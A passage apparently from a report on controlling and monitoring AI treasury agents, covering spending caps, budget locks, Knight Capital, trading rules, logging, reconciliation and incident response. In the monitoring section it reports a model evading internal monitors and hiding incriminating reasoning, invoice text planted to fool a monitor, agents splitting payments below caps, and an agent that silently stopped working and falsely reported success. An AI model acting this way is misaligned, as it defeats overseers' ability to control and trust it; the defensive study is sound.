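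| Sequence rule | No euro sales until the payroll money is in a separate account | Selling the euros set aside for Monday's payroll | A wrong payment made in the right order |

Some of these limits need information from outside the system they protect. A price band is useless if the gateway takes the "market rate" from the same broker whose quote it is checking. Enforcing a sequence rule may require checking what happened at Bank B before allowing a trade at the broker.

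The gateway should refuse an action if any limit forbids it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a working gateway that applies limits this way to companies' use of language models. That gateway also blocks only what the limit covers, so a user who exhausts the budget for one family of models can keep using the others. Similarly, when one supplier reaches its weekly cap, the agent should still be able to pay the other 299.

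Some consumer platforms already offer such limits. According to Finder, Coinbase lets customers cap an agent's capital and the size of its trades, and Robinhood gives the agent a separate account that the customer funds. If the agent cannot borrow or draw on other accounts, the balance acts as a cumulative cap without a separate running total.

### How much a fault can cost

Suppose the treasury agent starts making wrong payments. The most it can send before somebody stops it is

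loss ≤ min(C, r × s × (t₁ + t₂)),

where C is the cumulative cap over the whole incident, r is the number of payments a minute, s is the size of each payment, t₁ is the time to detect the problem and t₂ is the time to stop the agent. If the agent makes five payments of £2,000 a minute, and it takes 30 minutes to notice and 10 more to stop it, it sends 5 × £2,000 × 40 = £400,000. With a cap of £50,000 an hour, it sends £50,000 and the gateway refuses the rest.

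This is an upper bound only if r and s are limits that software enforces, not averages. £2,000 is only the agent's average payment, and a fraudster would choose the largest amount that the gateway accepts. If the gateway capped each payment at €10,000 (about £8,700) but there was no cumulative cap, the company could lose £1.74 million in the same 40 minutes. The formula counts only the money that leaves the accounts, so it excludes both what the company later recovers and knock-on costs such as late fees.

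The effect of an hourly cap also depends on how the hour is measured. If a £50,000 cap resets on the hour, the agent can send £50,000 between 9:55 and 10:00 and another £50,000 between 10:00 and 10:05 without exceeding it. A rolling cap, which counts everything sent in the previous 60 minutes, prevents this. Many programs instead use a "token bucket", in which the agent starts with an allowance that refills steadily. A full bucket of £50,000 that refills at £50,000 an hour would allow about £83,000 in 40 minutes.

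Separate accounts cause a similar problem. If the company has three accounts and caps each at £50,000 an hour, the agent can send £150,000. The table shows the most it could send in the 40 minutes:

| Cap | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| None | £400,000 |
| £50,000 per rolling hour, across all accounts | £50,000 |
| £50,000 per clock hour, across all accounts | £100,000 |
| £50,000 per rolling hour, on each of three accounts | £150,000 |
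| £50,000 per clock hour, on each of three accounts | £300,000 |

A bank can apply a cap only to the accounts it holds, so the company's gateway has to apply the overall one.

An hourly cap does little against a slow fault. If nobody notices the fault for five eight-hour working days, an hourly cap of £50,000 permits a total of £2 million. The company therefore needs daily and weekly caps as well.

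A lower cap reduces the possible loss but blocks more legitimate payments. Suppose the agent pays 100 invoices of £2,000 in an eight-hour day, or 12.5 an hour on average. If invoices fell due at random, more than 25 would do so in about one hour in 1,800, so the £50,000 cap would block a legitimate payment roughly once a year. In practice, invoices bunch at the end of the month and vary in size, so the cap would block legitimate payments more often. The treasurer could schedule a higher limit for those days in advance, which is safer than raising it in a hurry while suppliers are waiting.

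### Sharing one budget

Suppose all four copies of the agent share the £50,000 hourly cap and have spent £48,000. In the same second, each copy looks up the total, finds that a £2,000 payment would fit, and sends one. They have now spent £56,000, although each copy checked the limit correctly.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overspent. In an experiment based on one type of incident, agents that shared a budget exceeded it in all 30 runs without a lock, and in none of 30 runs with a properly locked counter, which only one agent can use at a time. The agents were spending on language model fees, but the error would be the same with payments. Khan collected the incidents from public bug reports, so the catalogue is not evidence of how common such overruns are.

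The remedy is to reserve the money before acting. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes between checking that an action fits the budget, which holds nothing back, and reserving the amount it may need. For payments, a reservation could work like this:

1. Copy 3 asks the gateway to pay £2,000.
2. In one indivisible step, the gateway checks that £2,000 remains and subtracts it from the budget.
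3. The gateway sends the payment to Bank B.
4. If the bank accepts, the reservation becomes spending. If the bank refuses, the gateway returns the £2,000 to the budget.
5. If no answer comes, the gateway keeps the £2,000 reserved until it learns what happened.

*Agent libOS* is similarly cautious when the outcome is unclear, and counts the maximum against the budget if it has no better measurement. The drawback is that an outage at Bank B could leave 25 payments in doubt and tie up the whole hourly budget, though the agent probably shouldn't send more payments to a bank that isn't responding.

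Alternatively, the company can divide the budget among the copies, as a parent agent can among its helpers. This needs less coordination, but one copy may run out while another has money to spare. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, divided budgets between parents and helpers but accepted negative amounts. An agent with £50,000 could have given a helper minus £10,000 and ended up with £60,000. The next version fixed this, but the error shows why a company should test its limits with absurd inputs as well as large ones.

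### Making a retry count once

When Bank B does not answer, the agent also has to decide whether to retry the payment. The bank may never have received the instruction, or it may have paid the supplier and its reply got lost. If 1% of the agent's 100 daily payments get no reply, half of those went through, and the agent retries them all, it will make one duplicate payment every two days on average.

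An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request to prevent it from taking effect twice. The gateway might label the German payment "invoice 4417, first instalment", and Bank B stores that label with the result. If the same request arrives again with that label, the bank returns the stored result without paying again. If the label is the same but the amount is different, the bank should reject the request.

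The retry has to use the same key as the first attempt. If a language model writes a new key each time, the bank can't recognize the retry as a duplicate, so an ordinary program should derive the key from the invoice and store it before sending anything. The key also works only at the bank that stored it. If the agent switches from Bank B to Bank A to pay the same invoice, Bank A will treat the payment as new. The gateway should therefore keep its own list of keys and block payment through a second bank while the outcome of the first payment is unknown.

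### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The most famous failure of operating limits, at the broker Knight Capital, did not involve AI. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order software cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

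Knight's software, called SMARS, took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the original. A function called Power Peg did this, using a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a setting inside each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

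From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The eighth server then received 212 customer orders with the reused flag and started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders after the originals were filled. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

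Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unmatched trades, but no software stopped orders when the account exceeded it. Knight also had no overall capital limit that could block orders automatically. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits and sent no alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but the tool fell behind as volume rose and gave them inaccurate figures. A separate price limit did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

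Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of these positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

While SMARS was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old code and further customer orders started Power Peg on them too. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident.

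Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Limits required before a trade

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to markets. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in October 2013 and said the case was its first enforcement action under the rule. The EU's equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that use trading algorithms. Britain has kept RTS 6's main article on limits in the same words, in a chapter headed *Resilience of Trading Systems*. The American requirements below come from the Code of Federal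 Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One order | Reject orders outside set price or size limits | Block orders outside set prices, values or volumes |
| Total | Reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole broker | Set market and credit risk limits, and block orders that threaten the firm's risk thresholds |
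| Speed and repetition | Check price and size over short periods, and reject apparent duplicates | Cap the number of messages, and disable trading after a set number of repetitions |
| Control of the limits | The broker has "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits | A firm that gives clients direct market access must alone control the limits on their orders |

RTS 6 requires the system to turn off after a set number of repetitions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. It also requires firms to count an order towards their limits as soon as they send it, which works like a reservation. Knight's position limits did not include orders it had sent that had not yet traded. Under RTS 6, firms must also test their controls every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The treasury company could test its gateway the same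 way, since Knight's monitoring tool became unreliable when it was busiest.

In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, explains how supervisors should interpret these duties. It treats hard blocks, which traders cannot override themselves, as mandatory, and strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn traders but let them proceed. The briefing is not binding, but in *Mind the gaps* the consultancy Deloitte expects it to have a large effect on how national regulators supervise firms.

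A soft block may not help much with an agent. A human trader who sees a warning may notice a typing mistake, but an agent that misread an invoice may confirm the wrong amount. The agent's limits should be hard blocks, and any warning should go to a person.

### Applying trading rules to agents

These rules apply to brokers and investment firms trading on markets, so they do not cover the treasury agent's supplier payments. The company can still copy their design, but not all of it will fit. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

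ESMA recommends writing hard blocks into the trading algorithm itself where possible, but a language model has no equivalent place for a limit. A trading firm can also check every order just before it goes to the market, whereas the treasury agent's payments can leave through either bank, the broker account or a company card.

The RTS 6 limit on repetitions also needs adapting. It counts how often a firm has applied a trading strategy, but an agent may reach the same result by different steps each time. The gateway should therefore count results, such as payments to one supplier or total euros bought.

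### Splitting an action to stay below a cap

If a supplier sends an invoice for €12,000 and the gateway blocks any single payment above €10,000, an agent whose goal is to clear invoices may make two payments of €6,000. The agent does not have to intend to evade the limit to do this, because paying in instalments is a normal solution in other cases.

Traders may also be tempted to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones, which ESMA says they must not be able to do. Firms cannot simply ban splitting, because it is also a normal way to trade large orders without moving the price.

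The treasury company can add up all payments for the same invoice and compare the total with the cap. A supplier could then split the bill into two invoices of €6,000, so the treasury company also needs a weekly cap for each supplier. A dishonest supplier with two companies could still split the bill between them. Each broader total catches more splitting but also blocks more legitimate payments, so the treasury company has to decide how broad a total to use.

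It also helps if the gateway responds to a refused payment by putting the whole invoice on hold until a person releases it. Otherwise, the agent can try a smaller payment for the same invoice, from the same account or another one. Smaller payments can also get around approval thresholds. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB's draft suggested human approval for transactions above certain amounts. An agent that splits payments could stay below such a threshold unless the software adds them up.

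### Exposure built from small steps

An agent can also build up a large risk through actions that are each reasonable. Suppose the treasury agent buys euros early so that it never pays a German supplier late. It makes 25 conversions of £2,000 a day, all at good rates and within the hourly cap. After 20 working days, the company holds £1 million in euros that it doesn't need yet, and a 3% fall in the euro would cost it £30,000.

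An exposure limit of £100,000 would stop this after two days. To calculate the exposure, the gateway has to add the euros at Bank B to those at the broker, include trades that have not yet settled, and subtract the euro invoices that are due. RTS 6 similarly requires trading firms to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time. If the list of accounts is incomplete, the figure could be too high or too low.

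Percentage limits can cause trouble even when the list is complete. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* describes a hypothetical executive who tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her investments. She has £1 million, including £250,000 of the shares, and moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent does not monitor. The shares are now 31% of what the agent can measure, so it sells some, although their value hasn't changed. To get back to 25%, it would have to sell £50,000 of shares.

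If the treasurer limited euros to a percentage of the company's cash, moving sterling into an unmonitored savings account could likewise cause the agent to sell the payroll euros, because they would appear to be a larger share of the total. A limit set as a fixed amount of euros avoids this problem. A limit that blocks further purchases is also safer than one that makes the agent sell, because a wrong figure would only delay a trade.

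ESMA warns that a series of minor adjustments to an algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This can happen to both the agent and its limits. If the treasurer raises the £50,000 hourly cap by 10% each time it blocks a legitimate payment, the cap will reach almost £130,000 after ten increases. Before approving each increase, she should compare the proposed cap with the original and recalculate the largest possible loss.

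## Monitoring: following actions across systems and detecting harm

Operating limits do not stop a treasury agent that overpays its suppliers by £2,000 a day, because it never comes near its hourly cap. Somebody has to notice the fault. That is the job of monitoring, a word that covers four activities:

- **Logging** records events as they happen, such as "copy 3 sent €2,300 at 10:14".
- **Observability** is the ability to work out from the records why a system behaves as it does, without having to add new instruments first.
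- **Detection** picks out the records that need somebody's attention, ideally while there is still time to act.
- **Audit** examines the records afterwards to establish whether the agent kept to its authority. For Mills, an audit should show both regulators and consumers each action, the authority behind it and its outcome.

A firm can do one of these well and neglect the others. Knight Capital had logging without detection when its staff left 97 error emails unread. A firm has detection without observability if it gets an alarm that payments to one supplier have doubled but can't find out which documents the agent had read. Audit seems to be a common weakness. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms lacked a structured approach to testing and governance, which left gaps in their documentation and in what an auditor could check.

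### What one log entry must hold

An investigator should be able to reconstruct an action from its log entry without asking the agent. For the German payment, the entry would look like this:

| Field | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Treasury agent, copy 3 | Which copy should the treasurer stop? |
| Principal | The company | Whose money was it? |
| Mandate | Number of the mandate signed on Monday | What authority did the agent rely on? |
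| Input source | The supplier's email and a fingerprint of the attached invoice | What had the agent read? |
| Tool call | The full payment instruction, with amount and account number | What exactly did the agent ask for? |
| Result | Accepted, with Bank B's payment number | What did the bank do? |
| Time | Sent at 10:14:07, answered at 10:14:09 | What else was happening? |
| Model version | The dated release | Had the model just changed? |
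| Task and step | The task's number and the number of the previous step | What led to this action? |

The input source is the easiest field to forget. Without it, a payment caused by a fraudster's forged invoice looks the same as an honest mistake. The company should also keep a copy of the invoice in case somebody deletes the email. It can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the copy is the document the agent read.

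The gateway should write the log entry, since it handles the exact instruction and the bank's exact reply. The agent's summary might read "paid the German invoice" when the bank had refused the payment. The gateway should write the first half of the entry before it sends the instruction and the rest when the reply arrives. Otherwise, a crash in between could leave a payment with no record. The log should include refused requests but omit passwords and tokens, because anyone who could read the log could use them.

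### Joining the entries into a trace

The German invoice led to five actions in four systems, so its log entries are scattered. A trace links them. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, built traces with OpenTelemetry, a standard that programmers already used to follow requests through ordinary software. Applied to the treasury agent, the method works like this:

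1. When the email arrives, the company's software gives the task a random 32-character number.
2. Each step, such as recording the debt or buying the euros, gets a number of its own. Its entry also includes the task number and the number of the step that led to it.
3. The agent's software attaches the task number to every request it sends to the ledger, the broker and the banks.
4. A separate program collects all the entries with that task number and arranges them in a tree.

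The company can't rely on its task number alone to trace an action through another firm's systems. Bank B may discard the number, and the broker will give the trade its own. The company can match the records by logging the other firm's number next to its task number, as the result field above does. For a euro transfer, it can also put the task number in the payment's end-to-end reference, which holds up to 35 characters and comes back on the bank statement. Even then, the company can't follow the payment through Bank B's internal checks.

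If the agent buys euros for 25 invoices in one trade, the log entry for that trade has to list all 25 tasks. Clocks are unreliable, so an investigator should establish the order of events from the step numbers. If the broker's clock runs two seconds fast, a payment may appear to come before the currency trade that funded it.

Common standards for connecting agents do not yet solve this. The Model Context Protocol is a widely adopted open standard that connects AI systems to outside tools and data. Mills says it lacks strong audit standards because its designers made it for general use, not for regulated finance.

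### Making changes to the log visible

An insider who redirects a payment will want to change the log as well. A hash chain makes such changes visible. It uses a function H that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and entry number i gets the fingerprint

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the text of the entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes an amount in entry 40 from €23,000 to €2,300, the fingerprint of entry 40 no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones.

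An insider who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. To limit this, the gateway can send the latest fingerprint to the company's auditor every hour. The insider can then rewrite only the last hour, or about 60 actions, without leaving evidence. The auditor's copy also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not. But a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it, or that the gateway recorded everything.

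### Odd actions, harmful sequences and bad outcomes

Some harm is visible in a single action. If the German supplier's last 20 invoices were all between €1,900 and €2,800, a program can flag a payment of €7,900 by comparing it with that history alone, even though the payment is below the €10,000 cap.

Other harm appears only in a sequence, as when someone changes a supplier's account number, pays an invoice and then restores the old number. A detector that examines one action at a time finds two routine edits and a routine payment, while one that has the trace and the ledger's history can flag every payment to an account number less than a week old. *TraceAegis* (2025) divides abnormal sequences into those that break the expected order and those whose steps do not make sense together. The treasury agent would produce the first kind if it paid an invoice before matching it to a purchase order,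 and the second if it matched one supplier's invoice and then paid another supplier.

Harm is hardest to detect when every action is correct. Suppose the treasurer tells the agent never to pay late, and it starts paying every invoice on arrival, 20 working days early. Each supplier receives the right amount, but if invoices total £200,000 per working day, the company has £4 million less in its accounts than if it paid on the due dates. At 4% interest, that costs £160,000 a year. Checking payments individually will not reveal this. The company has to measure the outcome it cares about, such as the average number of days between payment and due date, and compare it with last year's figure.

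### Reconciliation with the bank's record

Reconciliation compares two independently kept records to find actions that do not match. Bank B keeps its record without the agent's help, so that record can be used to check the agent's work. The agent's end-of-day report to the treasurer is not an independent check, because a false belief that affected the work will usually affect the report too.

| What happened | Agent's report | Bank B's record | Does comparing them reveal it? |
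|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent's credential | No payment | One payment | Yes |
| The agent believed it had paid but never sent the instruction | One payment | No payment | Yes |
| A retry paid the same invoice twice | One payment | Two payments | Yes |
| The supplier's bank returned the money the next day | One payment | One payment and one return | Yes |
| The agent misread €2,300 as €23,000 | €23,000 | €23,000 | No |

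To catch the misread amount, the company needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's reading of the invoice, such as the original order, if an employee entered it, or the supplier's monthly statement. The statement would show that the company had overpaid by €20,700.

A separate program should download the bank's record with its own read-only credential, because the agent could supply the wrong file. The program should match payments one by one, using the reference, amount and account number. Comparing only totals can miss errors that cancel out, such as a missing payment of £2,000 and an unexpected payment of £2,000.

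The more often the program runs, the sooner it can detect a theft. If Bank B makes transactions available during the day, a comparison every 15 minutes is much better than one each evening. However, a payment sent at 17:59 may not reach the bank's record until the next morning, so the program has to wait before it reports a payment as missing. It can immediately report a payment that is in the bank's record but not in the gateway's log, because the gateway should have logged it before the bank received it.

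### Why most alarms are false

Reconciliation either finds a match or doesn't, but detectors that look for unusual behaviour give uncertain results. Suppose the software supplier runs one detector for 100 companies, each with a treasury agent that takes 500 actions a day. After 20 working days, the detector has checked 1,000,000 actions. Suppose also that 100 of these were harmful, and that the detector flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

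If 100 of 1,000,000 agent actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise 95 true alarms and miss 5 harmful actions. It will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless actions, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms will be real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

where r is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful. Because b is only 0.01% here, f matters far more than r. A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. If it instead wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions, the share would rise to 8.7%. For half the alarms to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,500.

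If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the software supplier needs 84 hours of work a day, which is a full-time job for 12 people working seven hours each. They would find fewer than five harmful actions a day. A single company would get about five false alarms a day, which take less than an hour to investigate, and a real one about once every 21 working days. Its treasurer has time to investigate them all, but by the time a real one arrives she will have dismissed about 105 false alarms in a row, and she may well dismiss the real one too.

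A second check helps if it is independent of the first. If it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 true and 100 false alarms remain, so almost half are real. However, the two checks together miss 10 harmful actions, up from 5 with the first check alone.

The software can also hold every flagged payment until someone reviews it. This delays about 105 harmless payments for each harmful one, so it makes sense only if delaying a harmless payment costs less than 1/105 of the loss prevented by holding a harmful one. If the company would otherwise lose the full amount, the limit is about £19 for an average payment of £2,000 and £190 for one of £20,000. Delaying an invoice that is due next week costs almost nothing, so the software can hold it on weak evidence. Holding Monday's payroll on a Friday afternoon would cost far more than £19. Stopping the whole agent at every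 alarm would interrupt it five times a day, so that step needs stronger evidence, such as a payment on the bank's record that the gateway never logged.

### Tests on recorded agent runs

Published results for detectors look much better than this, mainly because the tests contain far more failures. Pathak and colleagues recorded traces from two multi-agent systems, one that answers questions about shares and one that helps write research. For the first, they combined 525 user requests with three sets of instructions and three language models, which gives 4,725 traces (the figure of 4,275 in the paper's abstract is apparently a slip). Their best detector, which used the standard method XGBoost, classified 98% of the test traces correctly. It caught 425 of 438 anomalies, and its reported precision implies one false alarm among about 270 normal traces.

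However, 62% of the traces for the share-research system were anomalous. If the same detector checked a million tasks of which 100 were anomalous, it would raise 97 true alarms and about 3,700 false ones. The share of alarms that were real would fall from 99.8% to under 3%. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single false alarm, too few to measure the false-alarm rate.

The anomaly labels also did not measure harm. Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it called any tool or agent more than once, so a treasury agent's run would have qualified if it asked its broker for a second quote. The detector's inputs included the number of tools and steps, so some of its accuracy probably comes from learning this rule. It tended to miss short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error, and a payment to the wrong supplier would look much like one of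 these.

A detector trained only on normal runs did nearly as well, with 96% accuracy on the same system. This may be the more useful finding for a company, because the treasury department has thousands of normal traces and very few examples of failure.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a small model that checks whether a plan suits its task and whether its steps form a sensible sequence. The model caught 86–92% of failures on outside test sets with unequal numbers of good and bad runs. Each check took 32 milliseconds, 17 to 27 times faster than using a language model as the judge. At 500 actions a day, the slower method would take only about seven minutes daily, so speed matters mainly to firms that trade many times a second.

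Language models also seem to be poor at recognizing when a run has gone wrong without special training. *TrajAD* (2026) altered steps in correct runs, let the agent continue from there, and found that general-purpose models struggled to tell the resulting runs from normal ones. The paper also trains detectors to find the step where a run went wrong, so that the agent can return to it instead of starting again. Returning to an earlier step doesn't reverse a payment that a treasury agent has already sent.

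### AI systems that watch other AI systems

Firms use language models as monitors because they can compare an invoice with a payment and explain what looks wrong. A separate agent monitors the planned actions of Meta's personal agent, Muse, and sometimes makes Muse ask the user for permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its newest model in September, reports that the company now monitors all of the model's tool use when outside customers use it, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to behave well and treats the monitoring as additional protection.

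A monitor built on the same model as the agent will probably misread the same invoices. If the monitor reads the invoice, a fraudster can also hide text meant for the monitor there. In the *PROVISO* test described earlier, a second model that screened the agent's actions approved a manipulated change to a scheduled payment.

Even monitors that work differently can miss the same anomalies. Pathak and colleagues found that XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the share-research test. The detector trained on normal runs missed 16, including all 13 that XGBoost missed. If the two had failed independently, the average number of anomalies missed by both would have been less than one. Both used the same 16 measurements of each trace, so both missed anomalies that looked normal on those measurements. The company should therefore give a second monitor different information. For example, it could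 receive the purchase order, the supplier list and the payment instruction, but not the supplier's email.

The company can measure a monitor's performance by planting errors in test traces that move no money. If it plants 20 a week and the monitor normally catches 95% of them, the monitor will miss five or more in only about one week in 400, so that many misses in a week is a reason to investigate.

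Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This can reveal a problem before any money moves. For example, an agent might write that the name check failed and that it will use the old account instead. But developers reported in 2026 that this text was becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that its newest model could control its written reasoning better than the previous one and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, the model evaded the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage.

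Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company found the model less likely overall to break safety restrictions. Still, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts feared that other developers would copy and extend one of OpenAI's design choices until people could no longer understand models' reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

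Less readable reasoning also makes alarm counts harder to interpret. If a treasurer's monitor flags half as many payments after a model update, the agent may have improved, or its reasoning may have become less revealing. She can compare the number of flags with the mismatches on the bank's record, which does not depend on what the model writes.

### Silent failure

All these detectors examine actions, so they can miss a failure that causes an agent to stop acting. For example, if the treasury agent's mailbox login expires, the agent may treat the inbox as empty, stop making payments and report no error. The treasurer would then see no alarms, just as on a normal day.

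Something similar happened when a Meta employee testing Muse asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. In an internal post that Paul reported for Reuters in September 2026, the employee wrote that Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors and at times switched off its monitoring for no apparent reason. This is one person's account, and Meta did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on it.

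A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals so that a separate program can raise an alarm when the signal stops. If the treasury agent sends one every five minutes and the alarm goes off after three missed signals, the treasurer learns of a crash within 15 minutes. A heartbeat would not reveal the expired login, though, because the agent would still be running.

A completion check compares the work that arrived with the work that the agent finished. A separate program counts the invoices in the mailbox and checks at 17:00 that the agent has paid, rejected or queued each of them. The program needs its own login, because a fault in a shared login may make the inbox look empty to both the program and the agent. A simpler check runs every hour and raises an alarm if the agent has made no payments. The agent makes 12.5 payments an hour on average, so if payments came at random,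 an hour without any would happen by chance about once in 270,000 hours.

An agent can also stop halfway through a task, for example after it has bought the euros but before it has paid the supplier. Every action it took was correct, so the failure is visible only as a missing last step in the trace. Software can list traces that have stayed open for more than a day. Pathak and colleagues describe other silent failures that leave no gap in the trace, such as a final answer that omits something the user asked for, or a tool that returns a wrong result without an error message.

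Monitoring can fail silently too. If the treasurer connects the agent to a second broker and nobody adds that broker's trades to the reconciliation, it will show no mismatches for those trades, whether or not any exist. The Paypers reports that the FCA found some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. A daily message such as "500 actions checked in five systems, 5 alarms" at least shows that the detector ran and which systems it covered.

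### What no single firm can see

Some failures are too subtle for any one company to detect. Suppose 200 companies use the same treasury agent, and a model update doubles its error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Each company now has one error a day on average, up from one every two days. No treasurer would notice this quickly, because at the old rate, 39% of days already had at least one error. But across all 200 companies, errors rise from about 100 a day to about 200, which would almost never happen by chance if the errors were independent. Mills argues more generally that when a widely used model changes, each firm may receive only marginal signals that do not prompt it to act.

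Agents can also cause harm together when none of them makes an error. If 1,000 treasury agents read the same worrying report about Bank B, and each moves £1 million elsewhere within a minute, the bank loses £1 billion in deposits. Each treasurer who checks her log sees only a prudent transfer. People also rush to withdraw money from banks, but they read the news at different times and interpret it differently, while agents built on the same model may read it at the same time and interpret it the same way.

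In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis. She argued that regulators have to ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She also said that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, so the danger is still mostly in the future.

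The Bank of England is trying to study the problem before it occurs, with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The BIS announcement *Project Logos* (4 June 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The central banks will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

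The announcement describes the design but reports no results. In a simulation, unlike in real markets, the experimenters can give every agent the same news and change only the model, which separates the effect of a shared model from that of shared information. But a simulated portfolio manager may behave differently from an agent that works within a firm's own limits. The project covers investment decisions, so it will provide little direct evidence about treasury agents that move cash between banks.

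Mills wants regulators to monitor the whole financial system as well as individual firms, for three reasons. Firms depend on the same few AI models and suppliers, so they are exposed to the same failures. Automation spreads harm from one firm to the next before anyone detects it. Because the models are complex, the problem grows unnoticed. He recommends that the FCA build AI tools that monitor outcomes across firms in near real time, look for patterns that no firm could find alone, and map which firms depend on the same suppliers. Human supervisors would still decide when to intervene. On his scale of autonomy, the FCA's systems could prepare actions for approval but not act continuously by themselves.

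According to The Paypers, the FCA is developing an agent to help supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, and is working on ways for firms to submit data that software can read directly. The base-rate problem applies here too. If such a tool checked every firm once a week and wrongly flagged 1% of them, supervisors would have about 90 false leads a week.

The tools also depend on what firms report. The FCA does not supervise the company with the treasury agent, so it could learn about the agent's payments only from the company's banks and broker. To link a small rise in errors at 200 such companies to one model update, the FCA would need their banks and brokers to record which agent product sent each payment and which model version it used.

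## Incident response: stopping an agent and handling what it has started

At 11:00 on a Tuesday, the reconciliation program reports that Bank B has made three payments of £2,000 that the gateway never logged. A thief may have the agent's credential, or a copy of the agent may have found another way to reach the bank. More payments could go out while the treasurer works out which of these happened.

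An incident is an event in which an agent, or somebody misusing it, causes harm. A near-miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because a control caught it or by luck. If the agent misreads €2,300 as €23,000 and the gateway's €10,000 cap blocks the payment, that is a near-miss. A payment to a fraudster is also a near-miss if his bank has already closed his account and returns the money in full. The second case should worry the treasurer more, because none of the company's own controls stopped the payment.

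Containment means preventing further harm from an agent while staff are still investigating the cause. Recovery means repairing the damage and returning to normal service. Closing the gateway may contain the agent, but it does not recover the £6,000.

### The order of work

The company needs a written procedure, because nobody thinks clearly while money is leaving the account. For the treasury agent it could run as follows:

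1. Decide whether to stop. The procedure should settle this in advance for the clearest signals, such as a payment that the gateway never logged. The treasurer does not need to know the cause.
2. Contain the agent. Staff close the gateway, revoke the credentials, and ask both banks and the broker to hold whatever has not yet gone out.
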